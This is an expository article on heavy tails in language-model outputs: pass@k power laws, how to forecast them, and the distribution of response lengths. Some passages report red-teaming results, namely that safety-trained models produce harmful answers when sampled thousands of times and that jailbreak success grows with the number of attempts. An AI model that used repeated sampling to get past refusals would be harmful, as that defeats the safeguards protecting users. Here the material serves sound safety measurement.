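# Heavy-Tailed Output Distributions in Large Language Models and Why Their Tails Are Hard to Characterise

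## What is the tail of a language model's output distribution?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a piece of text, called the prompt. The software around the model then draws one of these continuations at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The output distribution is the full set of probabilities for one prompt and fixed sampling settings. Nearly every answer that people see comes from the bulk of this distribution. The tail consists of the rare answers, which turn up once in ten thousand draws, or once in a billion. These include instructions that the model almost always declines to give and, occasionally, a solution that it almost always fails to find.

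Researchers are interested in the tail largely because language models are used so much. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that people query language models billions of times a day, so an output far too rare for ordinary tests to catch may still appear daily. How often such outputs appear depends on how fast the tail thins out. A tail that thins out slowly enough is called "heavy", a term that has an exact meaning in probability theory but many looser meanings elsewhere.

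### From tokens to whole outputs

A model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the answer or reaches a length limit. Settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, change the output distribution. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by taking the most probable token at every step.

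Each token probability is conditional on everything before it, so the probability of a whole output is a product. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from this formula, here for an output of T tokens x₁ to x_T:

P(output | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(x_T | prompt, x₁, …, x_(T−1))

An output's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 has probability 0.03. If each of 100 tokens had probability one half, that exact text would come up about 8 times in 10³¹ draws, even if the text were unremarkable. Every long output is rare in this way, so the rarity of a particular string means very little. The important quantity is the total probability of all the outputs that share some property, such as being a working bomb recipe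 or a correct proof. For a fixed prompt, that total is the per-prompt probability of the behaviour.

Texts have no natural order from small to large, so a distribution over texts has no tail until someone chooses a score that turns each text into a number. The score might be length, reading difficulty, or a judge's rating of harm. It must be graded for the tail to have a shape, because a yes-or-no behaviour has only a single probability for each prompt.

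### An unlikely draw or an unusual prompt

Dorman and colleagues studied TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. They gave it an ordinary opening about a rhinoceros in a big forest, so any rare output would come from the random sampling rather than from an unusual prompt. They scored each continuation with the automated readability index, which uses the length of words and sentences to estimate how old a reader must be to follow a text. A score of 1 corresponds to ages five to six, and 14 to a university student. Very few of about four million direct samples scored at the high end of the scale. When the researchers steered the sampling towards high scores, they did find such texts, many of them highly repetitive. In one, a rhinoceros's name turned into a long string of "rururu".

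*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which greedy decoding fixes the answer to each prompt and only the choice of prompt is random. Its procedure turns random numbers into strings of tokens, sends them to a model as prompts, and looks for those that produce extremely long or endlessly repetitive answers. A prompt that triggers such an answer does so every time, so the probability of a runaway answer is the probability of drawing one of these rare prompts. That probability depends on both the model and the prompt distribution, the population from which the prompts are drawn, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often real users would encounter the behaviour.

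The overall rate of a behaviour is the average of its per-prompt probabilities over the prompt distribution, so the same rate can arise in very different ways. A rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, or that one prompt in 10,000 always produces it and the others never do. A tester who tries 10,000 different prompts once each expects one hit in either case. If the tester instead chooses one prompt at random and repeats it 10,000 times, the chance of at least one hit is 63% in the first case. In the second, the tester will almost certainly see no hits, but will see 10,000 if the prompt is one that produces the behaviour. A filter on incoming prompts can stop the behaviour in the second case by blocking those prompts, but is useless in the first, where every prompt carries the same risk.

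Real behaviour tends to mix the two. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without using jailbreak prompts. Under greedy decoding, an automatic judge rated Llama-3.1-8B's answer harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. So a request that looks safe on one try often has a small positive probability of producing a harmful answer. That probability varies greatly between requests, and about a quarter of them produced no harmful answer from the Llama model even in 10,000 samples.

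### What "capability distribution" can mean

People discussing rare successes sometimes refer to a model's "capability distribution". The phrase has no standard definition, so whether a claim about tails is true can depend on which meaning is intended.

On the narrowest reading, a language model's output distribution is the spread of quality among its outputs for a single prompt. If we sample a thousand attempts at the same proof and mark each one, the marks form the distribution. The readability scores of the rhinoceros stories form the same type of distribution, but they measure difficulty instead of quality.

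On a second reading, the distribution is over tasks, and each task contributes one number, the model's probability of success on that prompt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) plots this distribution for the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and for several commercial and open models on 159 harmful prompts, where success meant a successful jailbreak. In most of these cases, many tasks had probabilities near zero, and the highest probability in the whole set was often as low as 0.1 or 0.01. This distribution does not show individual outputs. A mathematics problem with a success rate of 0.001 is one point in it, though estimating that rate takes thousands of draws.

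The phrase can also refer to differences among training runs. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the model's starting weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add long numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high scores on the longer numbers and one with low scores. To test a more realistic language model, they made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer of each, and trained them further on news text with 10% multiple-choice questions mixed in. One cluster of copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format. The other scored at least as well as random guessing, which gives 25%.

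Resetting the last layers approximates training from scratch with less compute. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used ten separately initialised versions of Pythia at each of five sizes. Capabilities again appeared abruptly and at random, this time during training. But a distribution with two humps is not the same as one with a long tail. Drawing more outputs from one trained model does not explore the distribution over training runs, because the model is a single draw from that distribution.

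### When a tail counts as heavy

The survival function S(x) is the probability that a score X exceeds a level x. It falls from near 1 at low levels towards zero as x increases, and the tail's shape describes how S(x) falls.

People from different fields are likely to define "heavy-tailed" differently, according to *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* by Nair, Wierman and Zwart. Some use the term for one particular distribution, others for any distribution with infinite variance. The textbook definition is broader and compares a distribution's survival function S(x), the probability of a value greater than x, with that of an exponential distribution, e^(−λx). A distribution is heavy-tailed if S(x) · e^(λx) grows without bound for every positive λ, and light-tailed otherwise. In other words, however slowly an exponential falls, a heavy tail will eventually exceed it by any chosen factor. The normal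 and exponential distributions are both light-tailed.

The product S(x) · e^(λx) may not start growing until x is very large. With S(x) = x^(−3) and λ = 0.001, for example, it shrinks until x reaches 3,000 and only rises back above 1 at around x = 31,000. The definition concerns only the limit, so it places no constraint on any finite stretch of the curve.

That example is a power law, the best-known kind of heavy tail. Its survival function falls as x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent makes a heavier tail. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, this function is a straight line with slope −α. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (Rácz, Ruppert and Filip, 2020), a guide for physicists who measure extreme flashes of light, explains that the variance is infinite when the exponent is below 2. When the exponent is below 1, the mean is infinite as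 well, and the average of a sample does not converge as the sample grows.

The log-normal distribution, in which a quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve, has a heavier tail than an exponential and a lighter one than a power law. It is heavy-tailed by the definition above, but it has no finite tail exponent. Its survival function curves downward more and more steeply on the same logarithmic graph, and its mean, variance and all higher moments are finite.

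The probability of a language model's output is a product of many factors, so its logarithm is a sum. Sums of independent terms tend towards a bell curve, which is why log-normal distributions are common where many independent factors multiply. Dorman and colleagues measured the log-probability of many outputs from their story model and found a strongly non-normal distribution. They attributed this to correlation, since each token depends on those before it, which makes rare outcomes more likely than independence would suggest. Even if the factors were independent, the bell curve would not be a reliable guide to the tails, because sums tend towards it in the middle of the distribution and may differ greatly from it in the tails.

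Extreme value theory also studies tails, through the largest of n independent draws. As n grows, the distribution of that maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, can converge to only three shapes, if it converges at all. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet shape, and the typical maximum grows as n^(1/α). Scores with a hard upper limit usually lead to the Weibull shape, as the maximum approaches that limit. The Gumbel shape covers cases in between, including the normal and the exponential, whose maxima grow very slowly with n. One formula covers all three shapes, exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)), with γ positive and equal to 1/α for Fréchet, negative for Weibull, and zero, as a limiting case, for Gumbel. The log-normal, which is heavy-tailed, also belongs with Gumbel, as Rácz and colleagues note in their classification. A heavy tail therefore does not always lead to the Fréchet shape, and a good Gumbel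 fit to a set of maxima does not rule out a heavy tail.

### What a doubling of the threshold costs

Suppose we know from testing only that a score exceeds some threshold t once in 1,000 draws. How often does it exceed 2t?

Suppose a draw exceeds a level t with probability S(t) = 1/1,000. If the tail is exponential, S(2t) = e^(−2λt), which is the square of S(t), or one in a million. If the tail is a power law with exponent 3, doubling the level multiplies the survival function by 2^(−3), or one eighth, so S(2t) is one in 8,000. The two tails are equal at t, but at 2t the power law gives a probability 125 times larger. A million draws would produce about one value above 2t under the exponential and about 125 under the power law.

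The comparison also includes two other tails that pass through the same point, one from a normal distribution with mean zero and one from a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.

| Tail | Chance of exceeding t | Chance of exceeding 2t | Chance of exceeding 10t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 3 billion | below 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |
| Exponential | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10³⁰ |
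| Log-normal | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 13,000 | about 1 in 29 million |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Reaching ten times the threshold is practically impossible under the light tails but takes about a million draws under the power law. The two heavy tails give probabilities within a factor of two of each other at 2t, but almost thirtyfold apart at 10t.

Under the power law, doubling the level always makes a score above it eight times less likely, whether the level goes from t to 2t or from 10t to 20t. Under the exponential, that factor grows with the starting level. When the number of draws rises from a thousand to a million, the typical best score doubles under the exponential tail and grows tenfold under the power law.

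### Where "heavy" means close to zero

All this assumes a score with no upper limit, and few language model scores qualify. Dorman and colleagues capped their readability index at 15. Even length is limited in practice. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) fits a heavy-tailed curve to the lengths of repeated answers to the same prompt, but has to cut the curve off at the length where the serving software stops the model. Strictly, any quantity with an upper limit is light-tailed, so calling such a score heavy-tailed describes only the shape of its distribution below the limit.

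A probability cannot exceed 1, so no distribution of per-prompt probabilities has a heavy right tail. When Schaeffer and colleagues call theirs heavy-tailed, they are describing how much weight lies near zero. Their condition is that the density of tasks at a small success probability p behaves like C · p^(b−1), for positive constants C and b. The share of tasks with a success probability below some small ε is then about (C/b) · ε^b. Dividing ε by 100 divides this share by 100 when b = 1 but only by 10 when b = 0.5, so tasks the model can barely do become scarce more slowly when b is smaller. The uniform distribution meets the condition with b = 1, although it is not ordinarily called heavy-tailed.

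A change of variable gives a tail in the usual sense. The average number of draws needed for a first success is 1/p, which has no upper limit. The chance that it exceeds x is the share of tasks with p below 1/x, or about (C/b) · x^(−b), which is a power law with tail exponent b. If difficulty is measured by −ln p instead, the tail is exponential, which is light. Whether the tail is heavy or light therefore depends on the scale used to measure difficulty, even for the same tasks and model.

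The weight near zero also means different things for different behaviours. In mathematics, it represents problems the model solves so rarely that a few dozen attempts would suggest it can't solve them, while for harmful requests, it represents those the model seems to always refuse when tested a few dozen times.

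## Why does success over many attempts follow a power law?

The weight near zero matters most when a model gets many attempts at each problem. Researchers measure success in that setting with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k independent attempts.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. At p = 0.1, the chance of failing every time is 35% after 10 attempts and about 1 in 38,000 after 100. Across a benchmark of many such problems, the share left unsolved after k attempts at each often falls far more slowly in practice, roughly as a power of k.

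### The pattern in the 2024 data

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from open models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems on one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the share solved by Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57%.

To estimate pass@k, they used a formula that Chen and colleagues had introduced in 2021. It takes N answers to a problem, of which C are correct, and gives the chance that k of them, picked at random without replacement, include at least one correct answer:

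estimated pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

With 2 correct answers out of 10, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives only 67%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The formula behind the 78% estimate only works when k, the number of attempts, is no larger than N, the number of sampled answers, so estimates for larger k are forecasts.

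Brown and colleagues averaged these estimates over problems and fitted the curve pass@k ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b)), where a and b are positive constants. Taking logarithms gives −ln(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b), which is a power law in k. Once a model has solved nearly all the problems, −ln(pass@k) is almost equal to the unsolved share, so the unsolved share follows a power law too. The fit was only approximate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct visibly departed from the curve on formal mathematical proofs, and the Pythia models solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts, which left no curve to fit.

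Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Brown and colleagues saw pass@k rise from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. They also tried picking one final answer per problem using majority voting and a reward model, which scores answers. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

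### How exponential curves add up to a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the power law by how success probabilities vary across problems. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems whose per-attempt success probability p is far above 1/k, and almost certainly not solved those with p far below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with p below about 1/k. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/k, the unsolved share does too, even though the chance that any given problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with k.

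The exact version starts from the density f(p) of success probabilities across problems. The unsolved share is the average of (1 − p)^k over that density:

1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, only small values of p contribute much. For these, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and we again assume that f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1). Substituting z = kp, a step that Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use in their short derivation, gives

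1 − pass@k ≈ C · k^(−b) · ∫₀^∞ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on k. Mathematicians already knew that a suitably weighted sum of exponentials can produce a power law. Here, each weight is the number of problems at a given level of difficulty.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. If −ln(pass@k) falls as k^(−b) for large k, then under mild regularity conditions the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1). Some such condition is necessary because the failure curve depends only on how much weight lies near zero, and a rapidly oscillating density could put the same weight there as a smooth one.

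Many distributions of difficulty do not produce a power law. If p is the same for every problem, the benchmark's curve is exponential. It is also essentially exponential if p varies but never drops below some positive minimum, because the problems at that minimum eventually account for most of the failures. If p is distributed uniformly down to zero, the curve is a power law with b = 1.

### A worked example

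Suppose the success probabilities p of a benchmark's problems follow the Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, whose density is 0.5 · p^(−0.5). Then C and b are both 0.5, and the mean of p is 1/3. One problem in ten has p below 1%, and one in a hundred has p below 0.01%. The table compares this benchmark with one where every problem has p = 1/3.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, p varies | Unsolved, every p = 1/3 |
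|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 100 | about 9% | about 2 in 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | about 1 in 10¹⁷⁶ |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | below 1 in 10¹⁷⁶⁰ |

A single attempt per problem cannot distinguish the two benchmarks, since both give a success rate of one third. With 100 attempts per problem, their rates of failing every attempt differ by more than sixteen orders of magnitude.

The decline is slow because the easy problems drop out first, leaving ones that are harder than average. The model's chance of solving any particular problem stays the same from one attempt to the next. In the varied benchmark, a randomly chosen problem has a 33% chance of being solved on the first attempt. If the first 100 attempts fail, the chance on the next is about 0.5%, and after 10,000 failures it is about 0.005%.

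For the same reason, further progress takes more and more attempts. Halving the unsolved share requires 2^(1/b) times as many, which is 4 times as many when b = 0.5 and about 10 times when b = 0.3.

### Waiting times with no finite mean

The unsolved share after k attempts is also the probability that a randomly chosen problem needs more than k attempts. If the power law continues indefinitely, the number of attempts needed has the same tail exponent b as 1/p, and its mean is infinite when b is at most 1. In the worked example, the model solves more than half of the problems within three attempts, yet the mean number of attempts needed is infinite.

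Meir and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget of attempts among a large pool of problems when the exponent b is below 1, which they describe as the common case for language models. If the model stays with each problem until that problem is solved, the number solved grows only as the budget to the power b, because a very hard problem eventually uses up most of the attempts. They proved that it is better to attempt each unsolved problem once and send it to the back of the queue if the attempt fails. With difficulties as in the worked example and an unlimited supply of problems, 10,000 attempts would solve about 70 problems under the first policy and about 3,300 under the second. They also found large savings in experiments on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and real software issues.

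A real benchmark has a finite number of problems, so its power law cannot continue forever. Among 128 problems drawn from the Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, we expect about one to have a success probability below 1 in 16,000. Once k is well beyond the number of attempts the hardest solvable problem typically needs, the curve becomes exponential again. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the curve instead levels off at their share of the benchmark.

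### Evidence from problems and prompts

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the mathematics problems and harmful requests mentioned earlier, using attempts that Brown and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected. In both datasets, the curve for each problem or request fell exponentially, while the curve for the average followed a power law for most models. The exponential fall was nearly guaranteed, because the estimator turns any count of successes into an almost exponential curve. The distribution of success probabilities across problems or requests is more informative, and for most models it had the weight near zero that the theory requires.

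One exception to the power law was Llama 3 8B Instruct, for which −ln(success rate) fell faster than any power law. Every request had produced at least one successful jailbreak within the sampling limit, so the model had no group of requests with near-zero success probabilities to slow the decline. The theory predicts this kind of exception, so it is better evidence for the theory than another good fit would be.

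The fitted exponents on MATH rose with model size, from 0.19 for Pythia-70M to 0.37 for Pythia-12B. For text jailbreaks they ranged from 0.26 to 0.49. These exponents were fitted over the measured range of k, but the theorems are about the limit of very large k. By its fitted curve, Pythia-70M would solve only about a quarter of the problems in 10,000 attempts, which is still far from that limit.

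Schaeffer and colleagues also computed each exponent a second way, from the fitted spread of success probabilities. The two values agreed closely on MATH but less closely on jailbreaks. Schaeffer's team suspected that the larger gap on jailbreaks came from the sampling by Hughes and colleagues, who drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped trying a request once it had succeeded.

The exponent is similar for a more recent model on a different kind of task. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix issues in real software projects. They fitted an exponent of 0.39, which fell to 0.34 after training with one reinforcement learning method. Halving the unsolved share takes about 6 times as many attempts at 0.39 and nearly 8 times as many at 0.34. They call the fitted exponent an effective slope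 because it matches the tail exponent only in the limit of many attempts.

### Why problems might pile up near zero

The theorems explain how the spread of difficulty produces a power law, but not why benchmarks have that spread. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures. One is that benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulty, avoiding sets that are too easy or too hard. The other is a selection effect, in which researchers are more likely to pursue and discuss a benchmark that shows a striking pattern. Under either conjecture, the exponent depends on both the model and the benchmark, and a different selection of problems could change it.

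*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write code in modules, links the power law to extreme value theory. If we treat pass@k = exp(−a · k^(−b)) as the distribution of the number of attempts needed, that number follows a Fréchet distribution and its logarithm follows a Gumbel distribution. The largest of many exponential variables also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, so one interpretation is that each problem has several hidden kinds of difficulty, and the largest determines how hard it is. However, the formula fits only approximately, and other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

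*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) shows the mechanism explicitly in a linear model that is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each attempt draws a noisy target and succeeds if the target is close enough to the model's prediction. Some inputs have much noisier targets than others, so attempts on them seldom succeed, and these inputs account for most of the failures that remain after many attempts. It is unclear how closely real language models resemble this linear model.

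### Problems with no recorded success

With 10,000 attempts per problem, a success probability of 0.00001 usually looks the same as zero. But probabilities this small determine how the success rate changes at 100,000 attempts and beyond.

Schaeffer and colleagues handled this by assuming a family of curves for the distribution of p, such as a beta distribution stretched or compressed to fit the observed range. They divided the range into bins and chose the curve that best matched the number of problems in each. The lowest bin runs from 0 to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts. The number of problems in that bin is known, but their values of p are not, so the assumed curve determines how they are distributed within it. On synthetic data that followed a known power law, this method recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit to the pass@k curve.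 Synthetic data cannot establish whether real problems follow the assumed curve below the measurable limit.

The assumption matters more for some benchmarks than for others. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalysed the published data of Brown and colleagues. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to solve 2 of 128 MATH problems and 87 of 140 programming contest problems. Any forecast for the contest problems far beyond 10,000 attempts is therefore mostly about problems that the model has never solved.

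Some of the problems that a model never solves may be very hard for it, and others impossible. A zero count can also result from an error in the benchmark. Brown and colleagues found that one of their 128 grade-school mathematics problems had a wrong reference answer, and it was the only one for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the reference answer. Fitting a smooth curve through zero counts treats such a problem as merely difficult.

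### Forecasting from fewer attempts

Making ten thousand attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so a forecast from a smaller sample would be useful. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticised both existing forecasting methods in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

The most common method plots pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line fitted by ordinary regression. Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equally large errors, but the estimates for a problem are not independent, because they all come from the same count of successes, and their errors differ with k. The line can predict success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues also criticised the binned method of Schaeffer and colleagues for putting too much weight on very hard problems. When they applied it to 10,000 simulated problems with uniformly distributed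 success probabilities, the fitted curve put visibly too much weight near zero.

Their alternative works directly with the counts. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β. For any choice of the two, it is possible to calculate how likely the observed numbers of successes and attempts would be, and the method picks the values that make them most likely. This is called a beta-binomial fit. It needs no bins, and a problem with zero successes requires no special treatment. The forecast is then

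1 − pass@k = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. For large k, this falls as k^(−α). A beta-binomial forecast therefore always ends in a power law, because the assumed distribution has one built in.

Kazdan and colleagues also changed how they divide attempts among problems. Knowing whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or 0.75 barely improves a forecast for 1,000 attempts, so they give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. The beta-binomial fit can use the results because it allows a different number of attempts for each problem.

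They compared the methods on programming contests, MATH and jailbreak prompts, again using data from 2024 models. In one comparison, each method was limited to 10,000 attempts across a whole benchmark, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem. The researchers checked the forecasts against results from 10,000 attempts per problem. Straight-line forecasts were particularly poor, and the binned method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. The new method's forecasts were the most accurate across the models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'.

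A simulation measured the effects of the fit and the sampling separately. With 64 problems, uniformly distributed success probabilities and only 256 attempts in total, the typical error in pass@1,000 was about 17 percentage points for the binned method and 0.4 for the beta-binomial fit. Adaptive sampling reduced these errors to about 5 and 0.2 points. But the uniform distribution is a beta distribution, so the simulation does not test how the fit performs when success probabilities follow some other distribution. On the real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to isolate the benefit of adaptive sampling. They also could not check success probabilities below about 0.0001, because even their reference data had only 10,000 attempts per problem.

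### A slow term that small tests miss

A good fit at small k can still give a bad forecast. Kazdan and colleagues warn that the unsolved share may be the sum of two power laws, one large and quickly falling, the other small and slowly falling. For example, suppose that from two attempts onwards

1 − pass@k = k^(−1) + 0.01 · k^(−0.2)

| Attempts per problem | First term | Second term | Unsolved share |
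|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0063 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0040 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

At 10 attempts, the second term is only 6% of the unsolved share, so a test of that size would suggest an exponent close to 1. Extending the first term alone predicts an unsolved share of 0.0001 at 10,000 attempts, but the true value is about 0.0017, 17 times as high. The two terms are equal at about 316 attempts, and beyond that the second is larger. That term could come from a group of very hard problems making up about 1% of the benchmark, or one or two problems in a set of 128.

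Singh and Singh found a similar effect in real data when they tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 127 grade-school mathematics problems. In 10,000 attempts each, the model's success rate was above 20% on every problem except one, where it was 0.13%. At 1,000 attempts, the unsolved share is about 0.002, almost all of it due to that one problem. A beta-binomial curve fitted to results for 64 attempts per problem predicted about 0.00001, some 200 times too low, because a smooth curve that describes the 126 easy problems well assigns almost no probability to an isolated hard one. On MATH, the same method instead overestimated the unsolved share, by 33% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 43% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

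These errors arise because results from n attempts per problem determine pass@k only up to k = n, and adding more problems does not help except in special cases. Singh and Singh calculated the range of forecasts consistent with a given set of results. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, with 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.00003 to 0.076, even if the distribution of success counts were known perfectly. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 0.0308 and 0.0319. The measured value was 0.031.

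## What else about model outputs is heavy-tailed?

On many benchmarks, the number of attempts needed for a first success has a power-law tail, at least over the range researchers have measured. Output length is a natural quantity to examine next, because a program can count tokens without a grader. It also matters to companies that run language models, since one very long answer can delay many short ones queued behind it.

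### Repeated answers to one prompt

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* reports the lengths of 100 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On average, the 99th percentile of a prompt's answer lengths was 10.8 times the median, compared with 6.6 times for an exponential distribution. The longest tenth of the answers made up 35.7% of the total length, only slightly more than the 33% for an exponential.

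The paper derives a power law for these lengths from an assumption about stopping. Suppose that each answer has its own chance p of drawing the end token at each step, and that this stopping rate stays fixed throughout. The answer then exceeds n tokens with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, about one answer in 23,000 gets past 1,000 tokens, but at p = 0.1%, 37% do. If the density of stopping rates near zero behaves like C · p^(b−1), the argument that explained pass@k applies again, with tokens in place of attempts. For large n,

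P(length > n) ≈ C Γ(b) n^(−b)

However, real stopping rates change within an answer. The paper's example of a low rate is a JSON object, a piece of structured data in which the model almost never stops before the final closing brace. The rate can jump after that brace, so the object may lengthen the answer without producing a slowly falling tail. The paper's breakdown by prompt type also casts doubt on the example. The 99th percentile averaged 6.9 times the median for code and structured output, which is close to the value for an exponential distribution, and 16.5 times the median for conversation and roleplay.

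The researchers then fitted several curves to each prompt's 100 lengths. They judged each fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions.

| Curve | Share of prompts where the fit passed |
|---|---|
| Log-t, three parameters | 93.1% |
| Log-t, one parameter fixed | 90.6% |
| Log-normal | 60.3% |
| Gamma | 32.0% |
| Weibull | 19.0% |
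| Exponential | 10.7% |

A length has a log-t distribution if its logarithm follows Student's t, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. The results are good evidence against an exponential, which failed for nine prompts in ten. They are much weaker evidence about the far tail, because 100 answers per prompt reach only to about the longest answer in 100, and the largest gap usually falls nearer the middle of the distribution. Student's t is symmetric, so a log-t curve can fit better than a log-normal one because of unusually short answers as well as unusually long ones.

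The fit also does not test the derivation, because the researchers fitted a log-t distribution, whose tail falls more slowly than any power law. With the setting they chose, an answer 10,000 times the median length is roughly ten times rarer than one 100 times the median. Under a power law with exponent 3, it would be a million times rarer. No service allows answers that long, but the log-t curve is useful within the permitted range. When the researchers replaced it with a log-normal curve in their scheduling software, the average delay per token rose from 0.67 to 1.63 seconds.

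Answer lengths vary much less for other prompts. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers to each of a small set of prompts from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and described the lengths as consistent with a heavy tail. But in the six examples they highlight, from mathematics, coding and long-text tasks, the longest of the 100 answers was 2 to 4 times the median length, whereas an exponential distribution would give about 7.5 times. A small ratio does not rule out a heavy tail, because the ratio also depends on how much the ordinary answers vary in length. However, Wang and colleagues did not test any alternative distribution, so their data do not establish a heavy tail either.

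Some answers may be very long because their text degenerates. *CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025) collected ten answers per prompt from 13 open models and found prompts where this happened in only some of the answers. If an answer falls into a loop, its stopping rate can stay near zero, as the power-law derivation requires. But such an answer would often run until the software cut it off, which would produce a cluster at the length limit rather than a smooth tail.

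### Answers to many different questions

In *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) pooled the lengths of GPT-4o's answers to different questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. They used 6,945 questions at temperature 0 and 7,356 at temperature 0.7. Of the four distributions they compared, the generalised extreme value distribution, which covers the Fréchet, Weibull and Gumbel shapes in a single formula, fitted best, well ahead of the log-normal in second place.

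The paper calls the lengths "Weibull-type" and concludes that they have an upper bound, but its fitted curve has none. Jiao and colleagues fitted the curve with SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, and obtained a shape parameter c of −0.41. According to SciPy's *Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, a negative c means that the curve has a lower bound and no upper one. The mistake may come from a difference in notation, since several other sources give the parameter the opposite sign, according to SciPy's documentation. In the notation used earlier, γ is 0.41, so the curve has the Fréchet shape, with a tail exponent of about 2.4.

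Jiao and colleagues also fitted the longest answers separately. These fits were heavy-tailed too, but the exponent was about 2.8 for the top 5% of answers and about 5.5 for the top 3%. The longest answer in that sample had 680 words. Extended to 5,000 words, the first fit predicts about one such answer in 400,000, and the second about one in 40 million.

The shape parameter was also −0.41 at temperature 0, where sampling is almost deterministic, so differences between questions are enough to produce this tail. We can infer little from it about how often any single question would get a very long answer.

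Mixing tasks can stretch the distribution further. In the chat data that *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used as normal traffic, 99% of responses were shorter than about 5,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model that writes out its reasoning, averaged 23,000 tokens on a 2025 mathematics competition. If a service handles both kinds of request, its response lengths can have a long tail overall even if neither kind has one.

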